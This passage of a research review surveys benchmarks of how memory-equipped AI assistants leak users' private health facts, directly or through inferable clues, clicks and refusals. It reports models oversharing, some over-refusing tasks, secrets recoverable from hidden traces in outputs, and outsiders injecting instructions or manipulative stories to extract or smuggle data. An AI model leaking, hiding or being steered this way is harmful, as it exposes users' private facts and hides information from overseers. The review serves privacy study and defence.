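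Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found CIMemories hard to reuse. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, they report that many labels are missing from the published data and that some memories make sense only alongside others. For example, "She began weekly therapy sessions" is about the user's girlfriend, but this is clear only from an earlier memory.

*It Takes Two* (2026) reports a rerun with a small Qwen model. Leaks again accumulated, reaching about 26% after 48 tasks with five runs each, much lower than the 69% for the larger Qwen-3 32B. Mireshghallah and colleagues had found that the smaller Qwen-3 models leaked more, so the two tests probably differed in more than the model. This makes percentages from different versions of CIMemories hard to compare.

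All the models in the original test date from 2025 or earlier. Researchers have since tested newer ones, but on different tasks.

### Agent CI Bench: assistants that read several apps

An assistant with access to Maya's calendar and to-do list can leak a health fact that she never told it. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 models for this kind of leak with a benchmark, AgentCIBench. Its 117 scenarios use six simulated apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each scenario specifies what the assistant's message must include and what it must leave out.

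In one scenario, a user asks for a quick summary of a to-do list in connection with a brunch. GPT-5.4 included an item about asking a dermatologist for a follow-up biopsy appointment. In another, a colleague asks when the user is busy. One model sent her the appointment titles, including "Oncology Follow-up / MRI Results", while Claude Opus 4.7 sent only the times.

The models leaked something in 68% of scenarios on average, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. The table shows five of the models.

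| Model | Scenarios with a leak | Refused | Leaks among tasks not refused | Required content shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 2% | 14% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 42% | 32% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 15% | 55% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83% | 3% | 85% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 0% | 98% | 97% |

Leak rates can mislead when models refuse tasks. GPT-5.4's leak rate was nearly as low as Claude Opus 4.7's, but GPT-5.4 declined more than four tasks in ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what the user wanted, though it was also the worst at withholding what it shouldn't have shared.

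The newest models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, were released in July 2026 and leaked in 28% and 45% of the tasks they did not refuse, respectively. Most of the other models leaked more often, but Claude Opus 4.7 leaked much less often, so newer models don't necessarily leak less.

Goel and Gurevych warn against treating these percentages as rates for everyday use. They built the scenarios with an automated search that kept the ones in which three other models completed the task and leaked something serious. The requests sound ordinary, but the private items are mixed in with similar harmless ones. The results are better for comparing models than for predicting how often Maya's assistant will leak private information.

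In the main test, the models received the apps' contents as text. Two Claude models also operated the apps themselves in 50 scenarios. Most of these runs ended before the model had produced a message, usually because it had used up its 20 permitted steps. In the runs that got far enough to count, Opus leaked in 6 of 14 and Sonnet in 8 of 10. These numbers are too small to give reliable rates, but two of the leaks concerned the health of people who had no part in the conversation.

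Sonnet told a colleague about an employee's prenatal screening results, although it had withheld them when given the same scenario as text. Opus was supposed to plan a Saturday car journey, but its message included another person's IVF appointment. The scoring system recorded that task as a failure, so checking only completed tasks would have missed the leak.

Like CIMemories, the study gives no separate rate for health. Gomaa and colleagues reported a separate rate for conversations about insurance, but in those conversations an outsider was trying to extract the facts.

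### PersistBench: memories that intrude on an answer

*PersistBench* tests only answers to the user, but it is still relevant to leaks. A model that can't ignore Maya's pregnancy when she asks about tax may also mention it when writing to a hotel.

The median failure rate was 53%, but Pulipaka and colleagues found rates from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen-3 that reasons before answering. They asked each question three times and counted a failure if any answer was bad. When they randomly swapped the memories between questions, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate. Most failures therefore depended on the memory seeming relevant to the question, rather than on models using every memory they saw. The search for hard cases had selected memories and questions that matched in this way.

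Another 100 questions tested whether the models could use a memory when it was relevant. GPT-4o brought up irrelevant memories on only 13% of questions but failed to make full use of relevant ones on 53%. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well at both, with failure rates of 18% and 2%.

The worst result involving health was for memories of school and education, which intruded on questions about health at a rate of 61%. This is the reverse of Maya's problem and doesn't show how often health facts intrude elsewhere. In a separate part of the test, models often went along with a user's stored beliefs when they should have answered objectively. For beliefs about health, the average failure rate was 89%, based on only 17 questions.

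In August 2026, Hannoon and colleagues reran the test on seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average failure rate of 56% for irrelevant memories. GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B were in both studies. GLM-4.7's failure rate rose from 47% to 58.5%, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 59.5% to 51%. A ten-point gap between two models on this test may therefore mean little.

### Privacy Collapse: how harmless training can weaken discretion

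Companies that build products on a general model often fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on examples of the work it will do. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that fine-tuning can make a model less discreet even when none of the examples shows a privacy violation.

The researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant and two equally useful answers to each. In the cautious answer, the assistant asked before using information from elsewhere, while in the eager one it used whatever it could find. For instance, when a user asked about a past appointment, the eager assistant gave the date and added that it had noticed the user discussing back pain and had found some articles. The researchers trained one copy of each model on the eager answers and another on the cautious ones.

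They then used the 493 PrivacyLens scenarios to ask the models whether it would be acceptable to include a private fact in a message. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before training | After cautious examples | After eager examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 91% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 82% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 79% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 83% | 2% |
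| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 66% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 62% | 25% |

Guessing would give 50% on a yes-or-no question, so GPT-4o mini had learned to approve almost any disclosure. Goel and colleagues' figures show GPT-4o falling by 16 points after cautious training and two other models by more than ten, though they describe the effect as negligible. Some of the damage may therefore come from the extra training itself, but the eager examples did much more harm.

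On PrivacyLens, the models only answered questions about sharing, and eager training lowered their scores by 70%. When they had to write messages for 100 CIMemories scenarios, it lowered their scores by an average of 15%, which is a better guide to what a recipient would see. About a quarter of GPT-4.1's leaks in that test gave too much medical or legal information to a recipient who had a legitimate reason to receive some. Most of the rest disclosed stored identifiers such as home addresses.

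Ordinary training data had a weaker effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on conversations about people's feelings, and the models' PrivacyLens scores fell by 24% and 20%. Customer service conversations lowered the scores by 17% to 19%, while school maths problems made almost no difference. Scores on tests of general knowledge and of willingness to help with harmful tasks barely changed, so a company that ran only those tests would not notice the problem.

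This should worry anyone building a sympathetic health assistant, because emotional conversations are an obvious choice of training data. But the study used GPT-4.1 and older models, and newer ones may do better.

### Who decides what counts as a leak?

Every leak rate depends on a list of facts that the assistant should have left out. In CIMemories, GPT-5 wrote the list and was then tested against it. This may have lowered its leak rate, since a model will probably withhold the facts it would label private. In Agent CI Bench, language models wrote most of the scenarios and their lists, and the researchers checked whether a sample of them made sense.

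The lists of what counts as a leak can look odd. In one live run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague called Nora the remaining items on a to-do list, and it sent all 12. The judge counted four leaks: calling a plumber, taking a blazer to the dry cleaner, a dog's vaccination, and sending a portfolio to someone at another company. The message also mentioned booking an annual physical check-up, which did not count because it was apparently not on the list of leaks, although many people would consider it more private than dry cleaning. The user might also have wanted Nora to have the whole to-do list.

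Judges agree well with people about what a message contains. When two people reviewed 50 outputs from Agent CI Bench without seeing the automatic verdicts, their agreement with the scoring system was 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was weaker, at 0.71, in *Privacy Collapse*, where two people judged 30 messages and the question was also whether a disclosure was inappropriate. For *PersistBench*, six people compared answers from eight models and ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judge. That supports the ranking, but individual verdicts could still be wrong.

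People who agree on what a message says may still disagree about whether the assistant should have said it. Guo and colleagues found that this kind of disagreement is common. Most people would presumably agree about an oncology appointment, but they might not agree about a vegetarian diet or a gym membership.

Maya may have told her manager about the pregnancy last week, in which case mentioning it does no harm. Researchers could ask a real user about this, but an invented user has no history or preferences beyond what the researchers wrote down. The tests also leave out the user's chance to read a draft and delete a sentence. And because researchers choose both the secrets and the tasks, their results can't show how often a real assistant has a sensitive fact in memory while writing to someone who shouldn't know it.

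### Real cases

The health leaks in these tests all involved invented people. The best-known real leak of this kind was about gifts, not health. In December 2024, OpenAI used ChatGPT in a live broadcast to organise a Secret Santa, in which each person secretly buys a present for another. Mireshghallah describes how ChatGPT wrote an email that reminded the group to keep their gifts a surprise but also revealed everyone's gift to the whole group.

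Taheri's experience is closer to Maya's problem because the typing speed her assistant put into emails was a real detail connected with her disability. Taheri noticed it, but a user whose assistant sends messages without showing them first might never find out. A manager who learns of a pregnancy this way has little reason to mention the source.

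## How can one test whether an unstated fact can be guessed?

The travel coordinator at Maya's company asks whether Maya needs anything for her work trip. Maya's AI assistant replies that she would like an aisle seat and fully cooked food at the hotel. The reply doesn't mention that Maya is pregnant, but the coordinator might guess, because pregnant women often avoid undercooked food and need the toilet more often.

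CIMemories would have counted no leak here, because its judge looked only for facts that a message stated outright. A test for inferential leaks must establish both what a reader could work out and whether the private fact caused the clue. For example, the assistant may have asked for the aisle seat only because it has a note that Maya prefers aisle seats.

### Running the task with and without the fact

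The paired test deals with both problems. Researchers run a task with the private fact in the assistant's memory, then do a control run with the fact removed and everything else unchanged. Another model, the guesser, reads each reply without seeing the memory and guesses what is true of the person who sent it. If the aisle seat comes from Maya's ordinary preference, it will appear in both versions and won't affect the difference between them.

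Suppose the assistant writes 100 replies with the pregnancy in memory, and the guesser says "pregnant" for 30 of them. It also says "pregnant" for 5 of 100 control replies. Those five guesses can't be due to the note about the pregnancy, so the note accounts for the remaining 25 points:

$$L = r_1 - r_0 = 30\% - 5\% = 25\text{ points}$$

Here $r_1$ is the rate of correct guesses with the fact in memory, $r_0$ is the control rate, and $L$ is the leak. With only 100 replies of each kind, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

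The control run works only if researchers remove every trace of the fact from the assistant's memory. If they deleted "ten weeks pregnant" but left a note about buying folic acid, the assistant might ask for cooked food in both runs, and subtracting one result from the other would hide the leak. Researchers can easily avoid this with invented memories, but a real user's memory is harder to clean because one illness can leave traces in notes about food, travel, money and sleep.

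Researchers also have to decide how many replies to collect for each task. Some collect five and count a leak if any of them reveals the fact. As with leaks over many messages, this raises the rate. If each reply has a 10% chance of revealing the fact and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of the five does is $1-(1-0.1)^5 \approx 41\%$.

The 41% counts the worst of five replies, which is reasonable for a safety test because one bad email is enough to do harm. Maya's coordinator receives only one reply, though, so the 41% doesn't measure the risk from a single email. Subtracting the control rate doesn't correct for this. In the invented example, the worst-of-five rates would be about 83% and 23%, and the leak would grow from 25 points to 61. Real replies to the same request tend to resemble each other, so the increase would usually be smaller.

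### InferPriv

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, ran a paired test on five models released in 2026. They invented ten people and gave each 27 everyday memory entries about work, hobbies, shopping and similar topics. They then added three entries pointing to one of ten sensitive attributes. Six of the attributes concerned health (type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome and gout), two concerned religion and two concerned money. The assistant had to answer ten routine messages, mostly about hotels, travel and meals. They excluded implausible combinations, such as a pregnant man, which left 950 instances.

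Huang and colleagues wanted to count only disclosures that a task didn't need. Three language models identified the explicit restrictions in each memory entry, such as a meeting at a fixed time, and judged whether a reply had to take them into account. The researchers settled the models' disagreements by hand. They excluded 2 of the 100 attribute-task pairs because the reply needed the sensitive information.

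Each model wrote five replies per instance and five more in the control run. The guesser, GPT-5.6 Luna, could make up to three guesses about each reply and had no list of possible answers. Huang and colleagues counted a leak if any of the five replies led to a correct guess, then subtracted the control rate. They also tested a privacy instruction, which told the model not to overshare sensitive information and to include only the details the recipient needed in order to act.

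In the table, "named" means that at least one reply used a word for the attribute, such as "diabetic". The "guessed" columns have the control rate subtracted.

| Model | Named, no privacy instruction | Guessed at first try, no instruction | Named, with instruction | Guessed at first try, with instruction | Guessed within three tries, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
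| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

With the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the attribute, so it would have scored perfectly on a test for direct leaks. The guesser still identified the attribute in 25.2% of cases with three guesses and 21.0% with one. The instruction nevertheless reduced both kinds of leak in every model, and the share of replies that met all the task's requirements fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

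These are worst-of-five figures. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the 21.0% could correspond to a rate per reply anywhere from about 5%, if the five replies were independent, to 21%, if they all gave away the same facts. The figures are also averages over all ten attributes, four of which have nothing to do with health. Without the privacy instruction, six of the ten attributes leaked at a rate of at least 20% in at least half of their tasks, for both GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

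The clues to pregnancy included requests for fully cooked food, pasteurised products, alcohol-free drinks, an aisle seat, extra legroom and a nearby toilet. A request for blackout curtains and a room away from the lifts suggested insomnia, and a request for less salt suggested high blood pressure.

Other clues came close to stating the fact. In the case Huang and colleagues describe in full, a fictional woman called Paula has type 1 diabetes and is going to a conference in Chicago. GPT-6.1-Sol, working without the privacy instruction, asked her coordinator for "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin". The guesser's first answer was diabetes, while in the control run it guessed only that she was vegetarian. Huang and colleagues counted this as an inferential leak because "insulin" was not on their list of words for diabetes, but most people would say the reply had told the coordinator.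 The gap between "named" and "guessed" therefore depends partly on how long the word list is.

It is also unclear how well the guesser stands in for a coordinator. The paper's formal definition gives the guesser both the incoming message and the reply, but the actual prompt included only the reply. A real coordinator knows what she asked, and may have noticed that Maya stopped drinking wine at company dinners. On the other hand, the prompt told the guesser to look for private attributes, while most coordinators only want to book a room.

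### Thinking longer, and removing the diagnosis

GPT-6.1-Sol named an attribute less often when it spent more effort reasoning before it answered. Without the privacy instruction, the naming rate fell from 18.1% at low effort to 4.9% at high effort, while the rate of correct first guesses fell much less, from 42.2% to 35.4%. With the instruction, the rate of correct first guesses was 24.8% at low effort, 21.0% at medium and 23.9% at high, with no clear trend. The model seems to use the extra reasoning more to check for forbidden words than to consider what a reader will conclude.

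Most of the memory entries Huang and colleagues used came from documents that named the attribute, such as a tax record listing type 1 diabetes along with insulin and glucose monitors. In one variation, they removed the name and kept the rest. With the privacy instruction, the first-try rate was 20.6%, compared with 21.0% when the name was left in. A memory filter that deleted diagnoses but kept related purchases would therefore have barely lowered the rate in this test.

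A bare statement such as "The person has type 1 diabetes" led to fewer correct guesses, 14.0%. The details in a record probably give the model more ideas about what to request. If so, an assistant that saves Maya's clinic letter creates a greater risk of this kind than one that saves a single line about her diagnosis.

### Is a helpful request a leak?

Paula's coordinator had asked whether to flag anything for the hotel. Insulin spoils if it gets too warm, and Paula might have been annoyed to find no fridge when she arrived. The test's prompt also included an instruction to accommodate the user's needs. One could reasonably say the assistant did its job.

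Huang and colleagues count the reply as a leak because Paula never chose to tell a work contact about her diabetes. They accept that assistants should be able to help with such needs. They suggest that the assistant ask for a fridge without mentioning medication, and get the user's approval if the request might still reveal the condition. In the test, the model couldn't ask Paula anything, so it had to choose between being helpful and being discreet.

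The rule for what a task needs is also strict. It counts only restrictions stated explicitly in the memory, and Paula's memory didn't include a need for a fridge. The strict rule makes the test easier to score, but it classes some useful requests as unnecessary.

A better test would score requests that need advance notice differently from mentions of things the user can handle alone. A hotel may have to put a fridge in the room before Paula arrives. Maya can choose cooked food at the breakfast buffet without telling anyone, so she gained almost nothing when her assistant mentioned it to the coordinator. Even if Paula would have approved the disclosure about the fridge, she didn't get the chance, so it is still right to record it.

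### A guesser trained on one model's habits

The guesser in *InferPriv* used general knowledge, as a coordinator would. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) asked how much more a guesser could learn by studying the model that wrote the message. A private fact might affect a message's length, layout or topics in ways that no ordinary reader would notice.

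Fairoze and colleagues set this up as a game. A model receives a set of memories that may or may not include one particular fact, then carries out ordinary tasks. A guesser reads the model's messages and has to say whether the fact was in the memories. Before the game, the guesser can practise on the public version of the same model, using memories it has written itself. Because the guesser knows which practice messages the model wrote with the fact in memory, it can learn how they differ from the rest. The researchers call a guessing model trained this way a decoder.

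The test on personal memories used 15 facts about one invented person from CIMemories. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the messages, and a small Llama model served as the decoder. For comparison, an untrained DeepSeek model searched the messages for facts stated outright, much as the original CIMemories judge did.

A guesser's "yes" is a true positive if the fact was in memory and a false positive if it wasn't. A guesser that always said "yes" would catch every fact but be useless, so Fairoze and colleagues measured the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which they call the advantage. Always saying "yes" or tossing a coin scores 0, and a perfect guesser scores 1.

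| Guesser | True positive rate | False positive rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
| Untrained judge | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |

The decoder found far more of the facts, but it also produced far more false positives. For a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted it to make fewer guesses on weak evidence, until its false positive rate matched the judge's 2.4%. It then found 14.0% of the facts, 1.7 times the judge's 8.2%. Most of its original advantage had come from those weaker guesses.

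False alarms matter a great deal when few people have the condition. If an assistant had a pregnancy in memory when it wrote 20 of 1,000 messages, a decoder with these error rates would flag about 13 of the 20 at its normal setting, along with about 313 of the other 980. Only 4% of its flags would be correct. At the cautious setting, it would flag about 3 of the 20 and 24 of the 980, and 11% of its flags would be correct. At either setting, an employer who acted on the flags would mostly suspect people who were not pregnant.

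One of the printed examples does show a trace that people would be likely to miss. Claude Opus 4.6 had written to a performance review committee about changes in a worker's productivity. The decoder detected that the model's memory included two books on adoption, although the email never discussed adoption. (The same email told the committee the worker's blood pressure, which is an ordinary direct leak.)

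Detecting that a fact was in memory is a weaker result than discovering an unknown fact, because the guesser must already know what to look for. The experiment also covers only one person and one model. The untrained judge looked for explicit statements rather than trying to guess, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from training. A guesser like the one in *InferPriv* would have been a fairer comparison.

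### When hiding a fact leaves a trace

Fairoze and colleagues got much stronger results with numbers. They gave eight models a secret number, told them never to reveal it, and set them harmless tasks such as listing random numbers. The decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. For eight-digit secrets, the best result was 41% of individual digits, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance. The decoders detected no leak at four digits or more from two of the smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast.

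The models seem to have given the number away by avoiding it. If a model lists hundreds of two-digit numbers and never includes 47, a careful reader might suspect that 47 is the secret. When the model's memory also held other numbers, the decoder could recover only the protected one. A more forceful instruction could make the model leak more. With a short instruction to keep the number private, the decoder got 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits right, which is below chance. With a long and strict policy, it got 64% right. The wording made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaked heavily every time.

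These rates are weak evidence about Maya's emails, because her hotel won't ask her assistant for a list of random numbers. But models also leave traces of a secret in ordinary writing. Fairoze and colleagues repeated the test with a one-digit secret and 178 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot. After they removed every digit from the replies, a decoder still identified Claude Opus 4.6's secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They also showed that an outsider who gets instructions into an assistant's input can make it hide a secret in a harmless-looking reply.

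Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect with words. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. Another model then read two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given the secret word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The highest accuracy was 79%, for stories by Llama 4, although no story contained its secret word. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

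Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme connected with the word. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reader's score fell to 25%, which still gives away information about the word, because a reader who picks the wrong story 75% of the time could reverse its answers. When told to hide "patience", for example, the model wrote about a man throwing plates and driving too fast. The stronger instruction did make the word much harder to name from scratch. Across the seven models, correct guesses fell from 45 in 210 stories to 2.

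Short jokes didn't reveal the secret, because the models told much the same few jokes whatever it was. A reply to a coordinator that contains only dates and a name is probably closer to a joke than to a story, but it becomes more like a story when the assistant can add thoughtful touches. No one has repeated this experiment with health facts in work emails, so the comparison is only a plausible guess.

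### Facts that emerge from several conversations

So far, a single note in the assistant's memory has contained the private fact, even if only as a list of medical supplies. Sometimes the fact is spread across several notes. Suppose a user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment, and in another conversation mentions the code of the programme they booked. Weeks later they paste in a public directory, which shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The assistant can now work out that the user is going to counselling, and where and when.

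In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built MemJoin, a collection of 288 invented cases like this. They used three models to check that no single conversation was enough to reveal the fact. Each case ended with an ordinary task that didn't require the fact. The researchers ran the conversations through six memory systems and had the same small model, Qwen3.5 9B, write the answers. They instructed it not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need.

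The model wrote three answers per case. A case counted as disclosed if at least two of them linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. The disclosure rate was between 5.9% and 13.9%, depending on the memory system. It was 22.9% when the model could read all the original conversations, and zero when it had no history.

*MemJoin* tests whether an assistant will make an inference and then state it, not whether a recipient could guess something the assistant left unsaid. Its scoring may also undercount harmful disclosures. An answer revealing that Maya was in counselling would not have counted unless it also gave the clinic and the date, though the counselling is what she would most want to keep private.

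The memory systems did better than the full history partly because they lost details. In the system with the lowest disclosure rate, the service, place and date all reached the model in only 60% of trials. Losing a detail is different from withholding it, since the assistant might need the lost date for something else. Memory systems could also make disclosure more likely. With the worst system, the model disclosed the fact in 15 cases where it had kept it private when given the full conversations.

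A further test showed how much disclosure depends on the links between notes. Yang and colleagues replaced the shared names and codes that linked the notes, and compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date remained visible. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% in one system, MemGPT, and from 16.4% to 7.7% in another, A-Mem. Checking each note for sensitive words would have found no difference between the original and altered notes.

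The model completed only 14% to 20% of cases across the six systems, and 13% with no history, though some tasks counted as complete only if the answer also left out private details. With other small and medium-sized models, disclosure ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%. Language models did all the scoring, and the researchers have not yet checked it systematically against human judgments. The cases cover many kinds of sensitive information besides health. The study gives good evidence that assistants can put such facts together, but only a rough idea of how often a leading assistant would.

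Recipients can also combine details from separate replies. Maya's manager might learn one week that she wants cooked food, and the next that she can travel only until the summer. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, calls this composition, to distinguish it from an inference drawn from a single reply. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) found it among groups of AI agents, whose individually harmless answers to the same questioner could together reveal a private fact. Li, Xiao and colleagues, in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), showed that an outsider can infer what an assistant remembers about its user by observing its choices over several ordinary requests, such as repeatedly picking vegetarian restaurants.

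An assistant's memory may make unstated facts easier to guess over time. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), simulated users talked to a support assistant over many sessions. An observer could infer more about them when the assistant consulted its memory, and the difference grew with each session. Testing one message at a time would miss this growth.

### Clicks, searches and page visits

An assistant that shops or books on the web also gives the site information through its actions. If Maya asks for trousers to wear at a conference and her assistant selects the "maternity" filter, the shop can record that choice even if the assistant types nothing.

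Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, tested this on Amazon and eBay. They wrote 180 shopping tasks, each with background about an invented user, some of it relevant to the purchase and some not. In one, a user with diabetes wants glucose test strips and has also mentioned a recent divorce. Two web-browsing programs each carried out every task with each of three models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini), for a total of 1,080 runs.

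Roh and colleagues counted each action that revealed an irrelevant detail. They classified each one as typed text or behaviour, such as clicking and scrolling, and as an explicit disclosure or one that a site could only infer. The table shows the counts for GPT-4o with Browser Use, one of the two programs.

| Type of disclosure | Amazon, typed | Amazon, behaviour | eBay, typed | eBay, behaviour |
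|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 182 | 905 | 58 | 28 |
| Inferred | 325 | 45 | 62 | 58 |

Typed search terms produced more inferred disclosures, the kind this section is about, than behaviour did, by a wide margin on Amazon. In the paper's example, a search for "blood glucose for single mom" suggests a divorce without mentioning one. The paper's headline finding, that behaviour reveals five times as much as typing, holds only for explicit disclosures on Amazon. With the same program on eBay, typing produced more of those too.

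These counts don't show what a shop could have guessed. The study had no control run, so some clicks might have happened without the private detail. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was also given the list of irrelevant details and the assistant's stated next goal, neither of which a shop can see. Some details, such as a preference for Bluetooth, were hardly private, and the models are now old. The study still shows that a test has to examine the record of what an assistant did as well as what it wrote.

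When the researchers told GPT-4o to be careful not to use irrelevant information, the rate of disclosures rose from 59% to 86%. This test covered only 13 of the invented users, too few to be conclusive, and in *InferPriv* a privacy instruction helped every model. Still, the result is consistent with the finding that strict instructions made secret numbers easier to recover.

### Refusals that give the answer away

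An assistant that refuses only when there is something to hide can give the answer away, and how much it reveals depends on how unevenly it refuses. Suppose Maya's manager asks whether she has any medical reason not to travel, and thinks there is a 5% chance that she has one. If the assistant refuses 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't, a refusal raises that chance to

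$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 32\%$$

If the assistant refused equally often in both cases, the chance would stay at 5%. Researchers can therefore also use the paired test to measure this kind of leak, by comparing how often the assistant refuses with the fact in memory and without it.

Database researchers met the same problem long before AI assistants existed. Suppose a clinic's database answers questions about groups of patients but not about individuals. It has already disclosed that the highest number of visits among Ann, Bob and Cem is nine. Someone now asks for the highest number among Ann and Bob. If the answer is nine, the database can safely give it. If the answer is lower, giving it would reveal that Cem made nine visits, so the database refuses. But anyone who understands this rule can work out Cem's number from the refusal. In *Simulatable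 auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed that a database should decide whether to refuse without using the true answer, so that the person asking could predict the refusal and would learn nothing from it.

US law has a similar rule for addiction treatment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards*, a clinic that refuses a request for records must not reveal that the person has ever been a patient. It may hand over a copy of the rules and explain that they restrict the release of such records, as long as it doesn't say that they restrict the release of this person's. An assistant could do the same by telling every manager that it doesn't discuss anyone's health, whether or not it knows anything.

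Current models don't refuse such requests consistently. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) found that some models refuse a request when it contains part of a secret and comply when it doesn't. A refusal can also state the secret, as in "I can't tell you that Maya is pregnant." In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), models revealed a protected value in 52 of 895 trials with hostile requests, and in 27 of those 52 they quoted the value while declining to share it.

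Deleting a fact can also leave a trace. When developers make a model forget a training record, it may answer questions about that record with an unusual "I don't know". *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) measures whether an outsider can tell from such answers that a record is missing. If Maya deletes her BRCA1 result, her assistant should answer questions about it as it would for someone who never had the test.

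### What a sound test needs

None of these experiments alone could show that Maya's assistant is discreet. *InferPriv* has a control run and repeated replies, but its guesser was untrained and received one reply at a time. Fairoze and colleagues trained their decoder but didn't measure whether the messages it read were useful to the person who had asked for them. *MemJoin* combines records but counts only what the assistant states, and *SPILLage* has no control run.

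A company could combine their strengths by running every task with and without all the records that point to a given private fact, and comparing refusals and clicks as well as guesses. Reliably distinguishing a 10% rate of correct guesses from a 5% control rate takes more than 400 replies with the records and as many without. The company should also publish the rate for a single reply, which describes an ordinary email, alongside the rate for the worst case among several replies.

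A test would be better with two guessers, an untrained one to show what a coordinator might notice and a trained one to show what a determined company could extract from thousands of messages. Each should get everything that one recipient would receive over several months, since that is what Maya's manager has in his inbox. It would also help to have people guess, because all the guessers in these experiments were computer programs and none of the studies measured how often a human manager would reach the same conclusion.

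The last requirement is a score for usefulness, as in tests for direct leaks. Huang and colleagues checked whether each reply dealt with all the restrictions that mattered for the task. Their check doesn't cover help that a user would have liked but never asked for, such as Paula's fridge. To measure that, researchers would have to show the replies to real users and ask which requests they would have sent.

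## What reduces leaks, and at what cost?

Before a hotel can learn of Maya's pregnancy from her assistant, software has to select the note about it from the assistant's memory, a model has to read the note and write a message, and the message has to be sent. Developers can intervene at each step. Separate health areas and deletion controls act earlier, but they also make the fact unavailable when Maya wants the assistant to use it. The remedies that researchers have tested since 2024 mostly leave the fact in memory and try to control where it goes.

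### Giving the model only what the task needs

A model cannot repeat a fact that it never receives. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) used this principle to build an assistant from two models. The first reads the user's request and stored data and selects the facts that the task needs. The second exchanges messages with the outside party, such as a hotel, and has access only to those facts. The first model never receives these outside messages, so a dishonest hotel cannot use them to make it release more.

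The researchers tested the design on 20 invented people, each with 26 facts, and eight tasks such as booking a restaurant table. An outsider asked for one fact at a time, either plainly or with a story meant to make disclosure seem right, such as an alien invasion. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini Ultra on the clearer cases.

| Design | Private facts withheld, plain questions | Needed facts shared, plain questions | Private facts withheld, manipulative questions | Needed facts shared, manipulative questions |
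|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all the data | 94.4% | 98.9% | 45.2% | 98.2% |
| Filter first | 97.2% | 88.7% | 96.7% | 87.3% |

With plain questions, the filter halved the share of private facts the assistant disclosed, from 5.6% to 2.8%. But the share of needed facts the assistant failed to give rose from about 1% to 11%, a loss that outweighs the gain if the hotel is honest. With manipulative questions, the assistant disclosed more than half of the private facts without the filter and about 3% with it, which is well worth the loss. The filter also helped more in harder cases, where it was less obvious what to share. It cut disclosures to plain questions in those cases from 21.5% to 7.2%, while the share of needed facts given fell by six percentage points.

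These are old models, and Gemini Ultra also produced the labels for what was private, which may inflate its scores. The outsider asked for each fact by name, so the results don't show how often an assistant would volunteer one.

The filter was less reliable for some kinds of health information. It let through physical health details that did not belong in a task 18% of the time and details of disabilities 24% of the time, but it always held back medication and family illness. It held back 90% of private facts when the researchers gave it the specific task, but only 57% when they gave it a broad label such as "scheduling" instead. Maya's assistant would therefore have more information for deciding what to withhold if she asked for a room from 3 to 7 March than if she told it to sort out her trip.

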